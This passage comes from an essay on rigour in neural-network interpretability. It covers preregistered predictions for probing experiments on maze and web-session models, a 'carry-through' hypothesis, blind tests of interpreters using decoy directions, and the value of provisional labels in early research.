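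The network needs to know the current cell and the goal to predict the next step in a maze, but it doesn't need to know the start. The probe still identified the starting cell 20% of the time in the trained network, compared with 5% in the untrained one. Another prediction was that the network would represent distance, but it did not.

After the maze result, the researcher proposed a second mechanism, "carry-through", in which a transformer copies information from distinctive positions in its input whether or not it needs that information. This implied that the first response in a web session would be decodable, but that a running count would not, because the network would have to compute it. Both were decodable, so the second prediction was wrong.

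A count rises over a session, so the probe might have succeeded only by detecting how far the session had gone. The researcher checked this by probing only at the fifth position, and separately by removing whatever position could predict. The strictest check reduced the gap to 0.220, still more than twice the limit. The researcher chose these checks after seeing the result, which is normally a weakness, but here they could only have helped the failed prediction, and it still failed.

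### What the dated record prevented

Without the record, the researcher could have decided that 0.152 was a small gap, or that the starting cell was relevant after all. But the researcher had already published a limit of 0.10 and the reasoning that made the starting cell irrelevant, and so had to revise the hypothesis publicly. Readers can see that its claim about what a network leaves out failed twice.

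The record still left the researcher a good deal of freedom. The predictions depended on a judgement about what each network needs, and that judgement could be wrong even if the hypothesis was right. For example, visitors who have just downloaded several large files may well request another, so the running count would help to predict the next item. The researcher also chose which features to test and where to set the limit. A prediction's publication date can't rule out that the researcher had already tried a similar experiment in private.

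The researcher also counts two successes for carry-through, one from the mazes and one from the web sessions. But the maze result suggested the idea, so only the web sessions tested it. Even that test has a weakness, because it is unclear how much the networks had learned about the order of requests. They predicted real and shuffled web sessions about equally well. The researcher gives carry-through only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it, which seems reasonable.

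The researcher reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the project's code for the data, probes, training and figures. Fixing a prediction in advance is especially useful here, because it limits how either a person or an AI assistant can explain the results afterwards.

### Testing the interpreter

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted preregistration, the practice of publishing predictions and methods in advance, after a series of false positives. For the cart, the researcher could write, "Ablating these four directions will lower the return by at least 50 points more than ablating any of 99 matched subspaces." The entry should also list the time lag, the rule for excluding episodes and the result that would make the researcher give up the name. Recording a prediction in advance adds little, though, if it is too vague or too easy to meet.

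A neutral label such as "Direction 3" implies nothing about function, but it is hard to remember among 40 others and doesn't show why anyone cared about the direction. "Push-correlated direction" is a better compromise because it names the measurement. The researcher could change it to "push memory" only after patching in a left push makes the rollout continue as if the agent had pushed left.

To test the interpreter directly, a colleague could prepare ten pairs of recordings. One of each pair would show a direction from a trained network and the other a decoy from the same search. The interpreter would explain all 20 without knowing which were which, then say which recording in each pair was real. Someone guessing would have about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of getting at least nine right.

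The choice of decoys determines what the test can show. If the colleague makes them by swapping action records between episodes, the interpreter has to recognise a real relationship with the pushes. Decoys from untrained networks are harder to tell apart from the real structure, because the architecture alone can produce such a relationship. An interpreter who passes with the first kind and fails with the second may be describing a by-product of the architecture. The interpreter could also spot decoys by a visible join or an odd scale. Even a perfect score would show only that the interpreter can recognise trained structure, not that the explanations are right. It therefore helps to compare the written explanations too. If those for the decoys are just as specific and confident, then specificity and confidence are not evidence that an explanation is true.

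The most direct way to check an explanation is to test it against a rival that predicts something different. Carry-through, the idea that the network copies distinctive inputs whether or not they are useful, has an obvious rival, which is that training kept the starting cell because it was useful somewhere. Rofin and colleagues found that training can build information the next prediction doesn't need, either because it helps with later predictions or because the network reuses its weights. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could start every maze with a random symbol that has no bearing on the path. If carry-through is right, a probe should recover the symbol late in the path about as well as the starting cell. If the rival is right, the symbol should be much harder to recover. This test can only choose between explanations that someone has thought of. Language models may help,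 since they can suggest many rivals quickly and the researcher need not believe any of them.

### When a loose story is useful

Many researchers would object that these rules are too strict for early work. Nobody knows in advance what a network contains, and a researcher who refuses to guess won't know which experiment to run next. This is a good reason to use loose stories to choose experiments. The idea that a Sokoban agent stores a plan led researchers to give it extra time to think and to edit its route, and either experiment could have counted against the idea. Carry-through began as an improvised explanation for a failed prediction, and within days it had produced one successful prediction and one failure in a new domain.

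The argument is much weaker once the researcher shares the story with others. A colleague who reads "action subspace" in an abstract may build on it without knowing it was a guess. A loose story is also harder to defend if the researcher tests it on the recordings it came from, or wouldn't drop it whatever the result. The cart researcher can reasonably keep "action subspace?" in the notebook, with the question mark, while planning the ablation.
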